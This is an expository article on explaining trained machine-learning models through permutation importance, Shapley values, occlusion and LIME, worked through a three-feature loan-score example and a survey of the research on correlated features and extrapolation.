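# Explaining Trained Models by Perturbation and Shapley Values

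## What a post-hoc explanation tries to find out

A trained machine-learning model is a function that takes a list of input values, called features, and returns an output such as a credit score, the probability of a disease or a label for a photograph. During training, an algorithm adjusts the function until its outputs fit a set of past cases. The result may be a formula with two terms or a neural network with billions of numbers, and nobody can look at billions of numbers and see why one loan applicant scored higher than another. Post-hoc explanation methods try to recover part of the answer after training, usually without changing the model.

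Most post-hoc methods produce attributions, which give each feature a number meant to express its share in an output. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish this narrow task from explanation in general, which also includes rules, examples and statements of what would have changed the result. They also distinguish it from interpretability, which they treat as a property of the model itself, namely how far a person can predict or audit its behaviour from its structure. Two families of attribution methods are relevant here. Perturbation methods change or remove inputs and measure the effect on the output. Shapley value methods, best known through the software SHAP, divide a prediction among the inputs with a formula from game theory.

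### A loan score with three inputs

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three yes-or-no features. Let a be 1 for an applicant with a high income, b be 1 for one with savings, and c be 1 for one who owns a home; otherwise each is 0. The model is

f = 40a + 20ab

A high income is worth 40 points. Savings add 20 more, but only for someone who also has a high income. Home ownership does not appear in the formula.

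In the lender's data, half the applicants have a high income and half have savings, and the two are independent. Everyone with a high income owns a home and nobody else does, so c always equals a. That leaves four kinds of applicant, each a quarter of the data.

| High income (a) | Savings (b) | Owns a home (c) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 |

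The average score is 25. The applicant whose score needs explaining has all three, so she gets 60, which is 35 points above average. Many attribution methods are rules for dividing up such a gap. This model is simple enough to understand without software, so anyone can check a method's numbers against its formula.

Even here, the question "how much do savings matter?" needs to be more specific. For this applicant, losing her savings would lower the score by 20 points. For someone on a low income, savings make no difference. Averaged over the whole data set, having savings raises the score by 10. The first two answers are local, meaning each concerns a single prediction, while the third is global, meaning it concerns the model's behaviour over a data set. Global scores often measure a feature's importance rather than its effect. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*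 (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature's effect as the change in the prediction as the feature's value changes, and its importance as its influence on how well the model predicts.

The case for explaining individual predictions is that a complicated model may have no short global summary. A linear model has one coefficient per feature that holds for every case. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) points out that a complex model lacks such a list, but that its behaviour on one sample is easier to describe. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), a simple probabilistic classifier gave one Titanic passenger a 67% chance of survival, against a rate of 32% for passengers overall. Being female accounted for the whole rise. Travelling third class counted against her,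 as did being an adult, slightly.

### What querying the model can show

Some explanation methods work only on certain models because they use internal quantities such as gradients. Others are model-agnostic and need only query access, the ability to feed in an input and read the output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko argued that without model-agnostic methods, a firm that replaced its classifier with a better one of a different type would have to teach its users a new form of explanation, and that it would be hard to compare how two different models treat the same case.

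Queries also reveal things that records of past predictions cannot. Suppose a second lender's model is g = 40c + 20bc, which uses home ownership instead of income. Since c equals a throughout the data, f and g give every applicant in the table the same score. A file of past applicants and their scores, however long, would not show which lender used which formula. A single query about an applicant with a high income and savings but no home would show this, because f returns 60 and g returns 0. However, no such applicant exists in the data, so the test relies on the model's behaviour on an input unlike any in its training data.

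Without query access, the distinction is lost. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for this situation that estimates attributions from the data and predictions alone. The paper acknowledges that such estimates can reflect only the structure of the data.

Perturbation methods and Shapley values have separate origins. Lloyd Shapley's *A value for n-person games* (1953) gave a rule for dividing what a group of players earns by cooperating, and had nothing to do with prediction. Leo Breiman's 2001 paper on random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, introduced permutation importance, which shuffles one feature across the data set and measures how much worse the model predicts. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied Shapley's rule to single predictions of any classifier, using sampling to avoid a computation that grows exponentially with the number of features. In 2016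 Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME, which fits a simple model to a complicated model's outputs near one case. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) placed six existing methods in a single class and proposed SHAP values as the common measure.

### Models that people can read directly

Some researchers think much of this effort is misplaced. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that where a decision can seriously harm someone, people should build a model they can read instead of explaining a black box afterwards. Rudin defines a black box as a function that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is secret and uses more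 than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a machine-learned list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of true and false positives.

There is a general reason to expect more comparisons like that one. On many real tasks, a large number of different models reach almost the same accuracy, which Breiman named the Rashomon effect. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, infer that one can often pick a simple model from among them without losing performance. Rudin reports that in a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a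 fixed data set. The argument is strongest for data like this, whose columns mean something to a person. It is weaker for photographs, where Rudin grants that interpretability is much harder to define, and it does not help an auditor who must examine a model that somebody else built and does not intend to replace.

Rudin also objects that any explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model. Worse, an explanation can match the model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model computes them. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal history but not race, and all three correlate in the data. An approximation built on race could therefore reproduce the predictions fairly well, and a judge who read it would wrongly believe that the model uses race. The loan score can be misdescribed in the same way. "She scored 60 because she owns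 a home and has savings" fits every applicant in the lender's data, but it describes g, the other lender's formula.

This objection is strongest against explanations meant to imitate the model, and an attribution need not imitate it. The statement that losing her savings would lower this applicant's score by 20 points is exactly true of f, although it leaves out most of f. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions", which seems fair. But an accurate summary may still answer a different question from the one the reader had in mind.

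### Three questions about an input

Does home ownership matter to the loan score? *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) approaches questions like this by defining what it would take for a feature not to matter. Its definitions can give different answers for the same feature, and the lender's data illustrates this well.

**Which inputs does the model's output depend on?** On this reading, a feature is irrelevant if changing it, with the others held fixed, never changes the output of f. Income and savings are therefore relevant, while home ownership is irrelevant. The answer doesn't depend on the data, because the question is only about the function and covers inputs that never occur. The question can also be asked locally. For an applicant with a low income, savings are irrelevant, even though they matter for some other applicants.

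**Which inputs carry information about the outcome in the data?** The outcome here is whether people repaid their loans, not the score. Suppose repayment rises with the score. Then home ownership is informative, because homeowners in the data average 50 points and everyone else gets 0, even though the model doesn't use home ownership. But once either income or home ownership is known, the other adds no information. Income is therefore irrelevant when judged by what it adds to the other features, although the score is zero without a high income.

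So the second question is two questions, and for a given feature the answer can be yes to either one and no to the other. Ewald and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doctor who has several biomarkers for a disease. The doctor may want to know which of them are associated with the disease, or which are worth measuring once the others are known. The paper also gives an example opposite to the lender's, in which an outcome is 1 exactly when two fair coin flips differ. Neither flip alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together predict it perfectly.

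Researchers often ask how much worse the best available model would predict without a given feature. The answer depends on which models are available. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, the outcome is the square of a number x, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. A column holding x² adds no information to a column holding x. But a straight-line model given only x can do no better than a constant guess, while one given both columns can predict the outcome perfectly. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for measuring this loss in performance, therefore warns against reading the resulting scores as general measures of statistical dependence.

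**Which factors cause the outcome in the world?** If someone gave a low-income applicant a house or a raise, would the applicant become more likely to repay? We can't tell from f or the lender's records, because a steady job might produce the income, the house and the repayments. The formula would add 40 or 60 points to the applicant's score after a raise, but that doesn't show that the raise would make repayment more likely.

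A feature can help predict an outcome without causing it. Rudin mentions a medical neural network that picked up on the word "portable" printed on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine. The word helped with prediction but did not cause illness. A cause can also add no information. If X affects Y only through M, then X is a cause of Y but adds nothing for someone who already knows M. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature's association with the outcome, taken on its own, can be used as a causal effect when the feature's values are assigned at random, as in a randomised trial. Loan applicants' incomes are not assigned this way. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) stress that without further assumptions of this kind, analysing a predictive model yields only associations.

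The first two questions can also have the same answer. Raskutti and colleagues show that the features a function does not depend on are exactly those that add no information to the rest, provided that the function determines the outcome without noise, that no feature follows from the others, and that some technical requirements on smoothness and coverage hold. Real data rarely meets all these conditions, and the lender's data fails the second.

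### Which question a user needs answered

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that many disputes about explanation methods come from confusing two purposes. An auditor wants to learn about the model itself, such as whether it has bugs, whether it breaks a law, and what it does with strange inputs. A scientist wants to use the model to learn about the phenomenon behind the data. Because the auditor starts out distrusting the model and the scientist starts out trusting it, a method that suits one may mislead the other.

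*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of the Shapley calculation. In the first, only features that the model uses can receive credit. In the second, features correlated with those can receive credit too. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality on a health survey of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. The first version gave body mass index no credit, and the second gave it a share. They do not count that share as an error, since it can reveal that a model depends on a sensitive feature through its correlates.

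For the audit, they trained a model to predict loan default on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features using each version, then set the top features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the first version's ranking. This was almost inevitable, because the test measured changes in the model's own output, and changing a feature that the model does not use cannot affect that output. That is still the right measure for someone who wants to know why this lender refused them.

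For the scientific case, they took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The second version recovered more of the 40 genes because it could credit genes that the lasso had dropped. The first version did worse partly because of the lasso. A related training method, the elastic net, spread the credit among correlated genes within the model itself. The simulation also guaranteed that there were 40 true causes to find. In a real tumour, a gene can correlate with the drug response without affecting it, and a method that spreads credit by correlation may also rank that gene highly.

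## Permutation tests: shuffling an input across a data set

To measure permutation importance, an analyst needs a trained model, a set of cases with known outcomes, and a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Squared error, for example, is the square of the difference between the prediction and the outcome. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on every case and record the average loss.
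2. Shuffle one feature's column, so that each case gets a value taken at random from the same column. Leave the other columns and the outcomes alone.
3. Run the same model on the altered data and record the average loss again.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second. The rise is the feature's importance.

The method does not retrain the model, so it needs only a few more passes over the data. Shuffling also keeps the same values in the column, so a file with 500 homeowners still has 500 afterwards. But it breaks the column's links with the outcome and with every other column, and losing the links with other columns causes most of the method's problems.

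### Breiman's score and model reliance

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write the score for feature j as

VI(j) = Σ [ L(y, f(x*)) − L(y, f(x)) ]

The sum runs over all cases. L is the loss, y the outcome, x the case as recorded, and x* the same case with a shuffled value of feature j. Dividing by the number of cases gives the average rise.

In *Random Forests* (2001), Breiman designed the score specifically for forests. Each tree in a forest trains on a random sample of the cases, which leaves some cases unused, or "out of bag". Breiman shuffled a feature's values among those unused cases, ran them through the tree, and reported the percentage rise in the forest's error rate. In one example, he predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one particular issue tripled the error, and a forest trained on that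 issue alone did about as well as one trained on all 16.

In a second example, on diabetes, variable 2 had the highest score, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest using only variable 2 had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 6 cut this to 26.4%, but adding variable 8, which had scored higher, cut it only to 29.4%. Breiman explained that variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2. If two features are identical, a forest uses each about equally often, so shuffling either one increases the error, even though adding the second to a forest that already has the first doesn't improve its predictions.

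Because the shuffle is random, a single run can mislead, and *xplainfi* recommends averaging over several. Common software repeats it five times by default, according to Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, although the usual advice is at least 30. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, remove the randomness by giving every case the feature value of every other case in turn. They also replace the difference with a ratio, which they call model reliance:

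model reliance = (expected loss with the feature switched) ÷ (expected loss on the original data)

A ratio of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means it makes no difference. The ratio can fall below 1 if, for example, the model treats a feature as raising the outcome when it actually lowers it. The ratio cannot be computed for a model that makes no errors, because the original loss is zero, but Fisher and colleagues also allow the difference between the two losses.

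### Shuffling and retraining on the loan data

Suppose the outcome the lender wants to predict is exactly 40a + 20ab, so f predicts perfectly and its squared error is zero. If we shuffle the income column across a large file, half the applicants draw the value they already had. For the other half, the score moves by 40 if they have no savings and by 60 if they do. The squared errors are 1600 and 3600, which average 2600. Only half the applicants are affected, so the mean squared error rises by 1300.

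Shuffling savings also changes the value for half the applicants. Among these, the scores of those on a low income stay the same, and the scores of the others move by 20, for a squared error of 400. The average over both income groups is 200, and since the value changes for only half the applicants, the average over all of them is 100. Shuffling home ownership adds no error, because f does not use it. If the outcomes also contained random noise with an average squared error of 100, the model reliance would be 14 for income, 2 for savings and 1 for home ownership.

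We can also delete a column and train a new model on the rest. Without income, the new model can still predict perfectly by using the second lender's formula, 40c + 20bc. Without savings, the best it can do is predict 50 for everyone with a high income and 0 for everyone else. These predictions are off by 10 for half the applicants, so the average squared error is 50.

| Feature removed | Rise in error from shuffling | Rise in error after retraining |
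|---|---|---|
| Income (a) | 1300 | 0 |
| Savings (b) | 100 | 50 |
| Home ownership (c) | 0 | 0 |
| Income and home ownership together | 1300 | 650 |

Income is by far the most important feature when tested by shuffling, but has no importance when tested by retraining. Both results are correct, because shuffling measures how much f depends on a column and retraining measures what the column adds to the others. An applicant who wants to know what drove her score needs the shuffling result, while a lender deciding whether to stop collecting payslips needs the retraining result. Retraining also gives the same result for f and the other lender's g, because it doesn't depend on how either formula works. Fisher and colleagues call the retraining measure "algorithm reliance" because it compares two models produced by one training procedure and does not measure how much either model relies on the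 feature.

Where retraining without the feature increases the error, the increase is half as large as that from shuffling. This is because the retrained model predicts as well as possible from the remaining features, while the original model uses a random value as if it were the real one. Hooker and Mentch prove a similar factor of two for linear models.

The example also shows that we can learn little about other models from one model's shuffling score. The models f and g are equally accurate, but shuffling income raises the error of one by 1300 and leaves the other's unchanged. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose reporting model class reliance, the range from the least to the most that any model of near-best accuracy in a chosen class relies on the feature. If even the top of the range is low, an analyst can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy, whichever model they use next.

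They used it on COMPAS, a reoffending score whose formula is secret, by finding models that reproduced its published scores fairly well. The range of reliance across these models suggested that race, sex and proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. That conclusion assumes that at least one model in their class relies on those features as much as COMPAS does, which no outsider can check.

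### Plots that use the same substitution

An importance score gives the size of a feature's influence but not its direction or shape. A partial dependence plot shows both by setting the feature to one value in every case, averaging the predictions, and repeating this for a range of values. For the loan model, the average prediction is 20 with savings set to 0 and 30 with savings set to 1.

That average describes no actual applicant. An individual conditional expectation plot draws a separate line for each case. Here, the lines are flat at 0 for people on a low income and rise from 40 to 60 for the rest. The partial dependence plot is the average of these lines. Both plots overwrite a feature without regard to the others, so they have the same problem as shuffling.

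### Rows that never occur

After the income column is shuffled, half the lender's applicants have either a high income and no home or a home and no high income, combinations that never occur in the original data. We can still rely on f for these applicants because we wrote the formula and know that it holds everywhere. For a model learned from data, however, they are a serious problem, because the data don't determine what the model should return for them.

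Suppose training produced f plus an extra term that adds 100 points whenever income and home ownership disagree. The term doesn't change the score of any applicant in the file, so this model also predicts them all perfectly. But because of the term, shuffling home ownership now raises the error by 5000 and shuffling income raises it by 6300. This makes home ownership look fifty times as important as savings.

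Real data sets have many combinations like this. Hooker and Mentch note that in a model with both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling would test pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) has a stricter case, where one feature is a density calculated from an image's size, width and length. Shuffling any of these four features produces rows that contradict the definition of density.

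To see how much damage this does, Hooker and Mentch simulated data where they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, feature 6 had a weight of 0, and features 7 to 10 had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Every feature was spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all were independent except the first two, whose correlation they set to 0 or 0.9. They drew 2,000 observations, trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model, ranked the features by shuffling, and repeated all of this 50 times.

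With no correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3, 4 and 5, although all five have the same weight, and often above feature 9, which has a larger weight. The linear models kept the correct order. In a variant where the first two features had a weight of only 0.8, more data reduced their inflated importance at high correlation, but some inflation remained at 5,000 observations.

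The linear model avoids this problem because its fitted slope is the same everywhere, including where there are no data. A feature's shuffling score therefore depends only on its weight and spread, not on its correlation with other features. In a forest, each tree divides the input space into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each box. When two features rise and fall together, the cases lie along a diagonal and leave two corners empty. Every box must contain some cases, so a box that covers an empty corner has to extend to the diagonal, and it may do so along either feature. Hooker and Mentch trained forests on data where only the first of two correlated features affected the outcome. In the empty corners, the predictions also changed with the second feature, so shuffling made that feature seem important.

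Neural networks trained on different samples gave widely different predictions away from the data, and these differences also add to the measured importance.

Extrapolation explains only part of the inflation in forests. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated twelve features, four of them strongly correlated. The algorithm chooses a tree's first split by evaluating features one at a time, so a feature with no effect of its own can look useful if it correlates with others that have one. When the algorithm had several candidate features to choose from, it chose such features for the first split more often than uncorrelated features with strong effects. A forest built this way does use the feature that has no effect, so a high score for that feature is partly a correct description of the forest.

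Later experiments support the result for forests more clearly than the one for neural networks. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ten-feature test, again with 2,000 observations. The forest's scores for the two correlated features were inflated, but the neural network's scores stayed close to those for independent features. The two teams trained their networks with different software, which may explain the difference.

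Zhu and Apley found something similar with 10,000 observations and models of equal accuracy. Shuffling ranked the features correctly for a neural network, but for a random forest it ranked a weaker feature above a stronger one. With only 200 observations, the scores for neural networks became unreliable too. In one of 100 repetitions, two features that should have scored about the same got 0.20 and 0.93.

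Linear models can also give extreme predictions on shuffled data. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted three models to the Boston Housing data, which has 506 records with house prices and 13 features. The best fit came from a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. Shuffling ZN, a measure of land zoned for large plots, raised this model's squared error by about 220. By comparison, always guessing the average price gives a squared error of only 84, the variance of the prices. A product of two features can become huge when shuffling combines values that don't normally occur together. The random forest's error barely rose, probably because its predictions are averages of prices in the training data and so cannot fall outside their range.

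SHAP has the same weakness when it replaces some features without regard to the rest. Its calculation on this regression for one house with a recorded value of 8.8 included a prediction of about −1000.

### Keeping the shuffled rows realistic

The most direct fix is conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature's values only among cases with similar values for the other features. For random forests, Strobl and colleagues used the trees' split points to sort cases into bins, then shuffled within each bin. This works well with a few features, but Zhu and Apley note that with many features the bins must be wide to hold enough cases, so shuffling again produces unrealistic rows.

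Fisher and colleagues suggest avoiding bins by training a second model to predict the feature from the others, shuffling that model's errors across cases, and adding them back to its predictions. The new values are then roughly consistent with the rest of each row, provided the errors are distributed the same way whatever the other features' values. This requires an extra model for each feature. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) acknowledges that this looks odd for a family of methods meant to avoid retraining, but the extra model can be simple.

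Even this can produce values outside the possible range, as Borgonovo and colleagues show with two features that correlate at 0.95. To prevent this, they convert each feature to a bell curve using the ranks of its values, shuffle the errors on that scale, and convert back, so no value can fall outside the range in the data. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the originals if the dependence between the features takes the form of a Gaussian copula.

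They apply the same conversion to knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial column that has the same statistical relations with the other features as the real column but carries no further information about the outcome. Replacing a feature with its knockoff and measuring the rise in error gives another conditional score.

In the ten-feature test, Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct conditional scores for the true formula. For features 1 and 2, the score is 0.167 with no correlation and 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9. Both methods came close to these values for the linear model and the neural network, but varied more for the forest. The test was favourable because the simulated features had exactly the form of dependence that the proof assumes.

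On the Boston data, where nobody knows the true dependence, the methods gave very different estimates of how much the regression uses ZN. The ZN score of 220 fell to 0.72 with shuffled errors but only to 54 with knockoffs. Both drops suggest that the original score was inflated.

Retraining avoids the problem, because each model makes predictions only for realistic cases. It requires one full training run per feature. Some researchers shuffle the column before retraining instead of deleting it, so that both models have the same number of inputs. Hooker and Mentch tried this on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington. Temperature ranked high under Breiman's score and low after retraining, probably because the data also include the "feels like" temperature.

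Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots instead change each case's feature value only slightly. They divide the feature's range into small intervals. For the cases in each interval, they shift the feature from one end of the interval to the other and average the change in the prediction. Adding up these averages along the range gives a curve that can be read like a partial dependence plot.

Borgonovo and colleagues built two importance scores on this design, with mixed results. The first averages the squared changes and was far from the true values. One reason is that its formula never adds up the changes themselves, so for a linear effect, doubling the number of intervals cuts the score to a quarter. The second score divides each change by the width of its interval. It gave features 1 and 2 the same importance as features 3 to 5, with or without correlation.

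Zhu and Apley add up the changes along paths that connect similar cases, and use the variance of the resulting curves. In their test with 10,000 observations, this gave the correct order for the neural network, the forest and a third model made of boosted trees. It took about three seconds per feature, compared with ten seconds to a minute for 50 shuffles. But the method requires short steps to be possible. In the lender's data, income is either 0 or 1, and changing it alone always produces an applicant who does not exist.

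### What a duplicated input should score

The conditional scores and the ALE scores disagree about features 1 and 2 even when both work as designed. For a linear model with features on a common scale, Zhu and Apley give the ordinary shuffling score as 2β², where β is the feature's weight. The conditional score is 2β²(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the feature's correlation with another feature. At a correlation of 0.9, a feature with a weight of 1 has a conditional score of 0.38, lower than the 0.5 for an independent feature with half the weight. As the correlation approaches 1, the conditional scores of both correlated features fall to zero, however much the model uses them.

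Hooker and Mentch accept this as a consequence of staying within the data, since one of the pair can make up for the loss of the other. Zhu and Apley consider it as serious a fault as extrapolation. Their case is strong if the aim is to describe the model. Every conditional method gives income a score of zero in the lender's data, and an applicant who read that f does not rely on income would be badly misinformed.

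If the aim is to learn about the world, whether high scores for correlated features are useful depends on the field. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) argue in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* that such scores can be useful in genetics, where a cluster of correlated markers may help to locate the variant that matters.

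*xplainfi* also includes a version called relative feature importance, which draws new values that fit only the other features the analyst chooses. Income scores 1300 when the chosen set contains only savings and 0 when it contains only home ownership. A conditional score therefore means little unless the report names the features in the set.

The disagreement also makes extrapolation harder to diagnose. *TRIP* (2025), which proposes a statistical test for the problem, treats an ordinary score far above the conditional one as a sign of inflation. But on the loan model, income has an ordinary score of 1300 and a conditional score of 0, even though f makes no errors anywhere.

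Looking at the predictions themselves is more direct. Borgonovo and colleagues plotted the regression's predictions before and after shuffling ZN and found a long tail of extreme values, which mostly disappeared under the restricted shuffle. With f, shuffled rows still score 0, 40 or 60, but with the odd extra term they would score 100, 140 or 160, which no real applicant gets. This check will miss wrong predictions that fall within the usual range.

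When features can substitute for each other, Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling them in pairs and then retraining the model. In the lender's data, dropping income and home ownership together raises the error by 650, although dropping either alone does not raise it. The number of training runs grows quickly with the number of features, since each pair needs its own run and ten features make 45 pairs.

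## Perturbing a single case: occlusion and LIME

Permutation importance measures a model's errors across a whole data set, so it can't explain why one applicant scored 60. The simplest method for a single case is occlusion, which replaces one feature's value, leaves the others alone and records how much the prediction changes.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion to test whether an image classifier recognises the object in a photograph or relies on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across each photograph and made a heat map of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, lettering on the bodywork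 produced the strongest signal in one of the network's inner layers, but covering the wheel affected the classification most.

### Where removing one input at a time fails

In the loan example, setting income to 0 lowers the applicant's score from 60 to 0, a loss of 60 points. Setting savings to 0 instead lowers it to 40, a loss of 20, and setting home ownership to 0 changes nothing. The losses add up to 80, but the score is only 60. The extra 20 points come from the term 20ab, which disappears when we set either income or savings to 0, so occlusion counts it twice. Each loss correctly measures the effect of removing one feature, but the losses can't be read as shares of the score.

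Occlusion can also understate a feature's importance. Suppose another lender's model outputs 1, for approval, if an applicant has a high income or a guarantor, and 0 otherwise. For an applicant with both, removing either one leaves the output at 1. Occlusion therefore gives both features a score of zero, although the decision depends entirely on them. A photograph of two dogs could cause the same problem, because covering one dog leaves the other in view.

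Removing features in pairs would work here, but if any one of three features could secure approval alone, we would have to remove all three together. The number of combinations doubles with every added feature, so testing them all soon becomes impractical.

### How LIME works

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) tests a random sample of combinations and summarises the results with a simple model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) mostly use a linear model. The procedure has five steps.

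1. Describe the case with on/off inputs that a person can understand, such as the words in a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. The model itself may use something else, such as individual pixels.
2. Draw random masks. Each mask turns some of the inputs off, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the model on each altered case.
4. Give each result a weight, which is smaller the more the altered case differs from the original.
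5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the on/off inputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The weight is usually exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered case and the original, and σ is a setting called the kernel width. With a small width, only cases very close to the original count. The fit minimises

Σ weight × (model's output − linear model's output)²

over all the masks. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a limited number of inputs and fit coefficients only for those.

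"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, applies it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one message, the most important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned from message headers, and no one could have known this from its accuracy alone.

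The choice of on/off inputs limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No patch is responsible for that label, so turning patches on and off cannot explain it.

### The loan score at different kernel widths

The loan model has only three features, so we can use all eight possible masks instead of a random sample. A 0 means a feature is off, and D² is the number of features that are off. Home ownership gets a coefficient of zero at every width, but the other results depend on the width.

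| Kernel width (σ) | Weight of a mask with one feature off | Income | Savings | Linear model's score for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (equal weights) | 1 | 50 | 10 | 55 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 51.2 | 11.2 | 56.2 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 54.6 | 14.6 | 58.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 59.6 | 19.6 | 60.0 |

With equal weights, each coefficient is an average effect. Income adds 60 points when savings are on and 40 when they are off, so its coefficient is 50. The coefficient for savings is 10. The linear model has a constant term of −5, so it gives the applicant 55 instead of her true score of 60. No linear model can match all the scores, because the effect of savings depends on income.

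As the width shrinks, the fit comes to depend only on the mask with every feature on and the masks with a single feature off. The coefficients approach 60 and 20, the same values that occlusion gives. The linear model then matches the applicant's score, but its constant term is close to −20, so it predicts about −20 for someone with no income or savings, whose true score is 0.

A narrow kernel also reproduces occlusion's other failure. In the model that approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, weighting all samples equally gives each feature a coefficient of 0.5, but both coefficients approach zero as the kernel narrows.

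The coefficients of 50 and 10 describe savings and income across all combinations, while 60 and 20 describe small changes to this applicant, so none of these widths is the correct one. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that choosing a width is especially hard when there are many features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* avoids the choice by using specific weights that make the regression return Shapley values.

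Another option is to replace the linear model, as *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) does. A decision tree with two splits would reproduce every loan score exactly. However, a tree does not give each feature the single number that most LIME users want.

### What mathematical analysis shows

Numerical features such as age have no natural "off" value. By default, LIME's software divides each one into four bins with equal numbers of training cases, and counts the feature as "on" when an altered case falls in the same bin as the original. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analysed this version for linear models, where the right answer is known.

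They proved that, with enough samples, each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, so a feature the model ignores gets a coefficient close to zero. But the constant differs between features. They tested a model that computes 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignores its other eight features. At a width of 1, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 for the first feature and −4.1 for the second, although the model uses both equally strongly.

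At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished while the first did not. This happened because LIME compares a feature's weighted average inside the original case's bin with the weighted average outside it, and changing the width moves the centre of the weighted samples. At 0.53, the centre fell in the middle of the bin, so the two averages were equal and the feature would seem to have no effect however many samples were used.

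Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that the linear model's prediction for the original case is generally wrong, even with unlimited samples. They measured distance between the actual feature values, while the software by default measures it between the on/off versions, so the exact width at which a feature vanishes in their analysis does not apply to the software.

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) studies a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a given shape is bright. If the shape covers several patches, hiding any one of them turns the detector off. In tests on a handwritten digit, LIME gave each patch a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1), where p is the number of patches the shape covers. With two patches, each gets about 1/2, but with five, each gets only about 1/16, because a random mask leaves the other four visible just one time in 16. An object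 can therefore look unimportant if the software divides it into many patches.

### How much the answers change between runs

With more than a few inputs, LIME can test only a small fraction of the possible masks. Two runs on the same case draw different masks and can give different explanations. Published measurements of this instability vary widely, partly because researchers use different settings.

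In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) explained 100 photographs ten times each and compared the 20 most important patches from each run. Even with more than 2,000 masks, the overlap was about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means two lists of 20 shared about 11 patches. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) also ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs, using its default settings, but found an average agreement of 0.889 in how the runs ranked the top ten patches. The studies measured agreement differently, but the definition of distance probably explains much of the gap.

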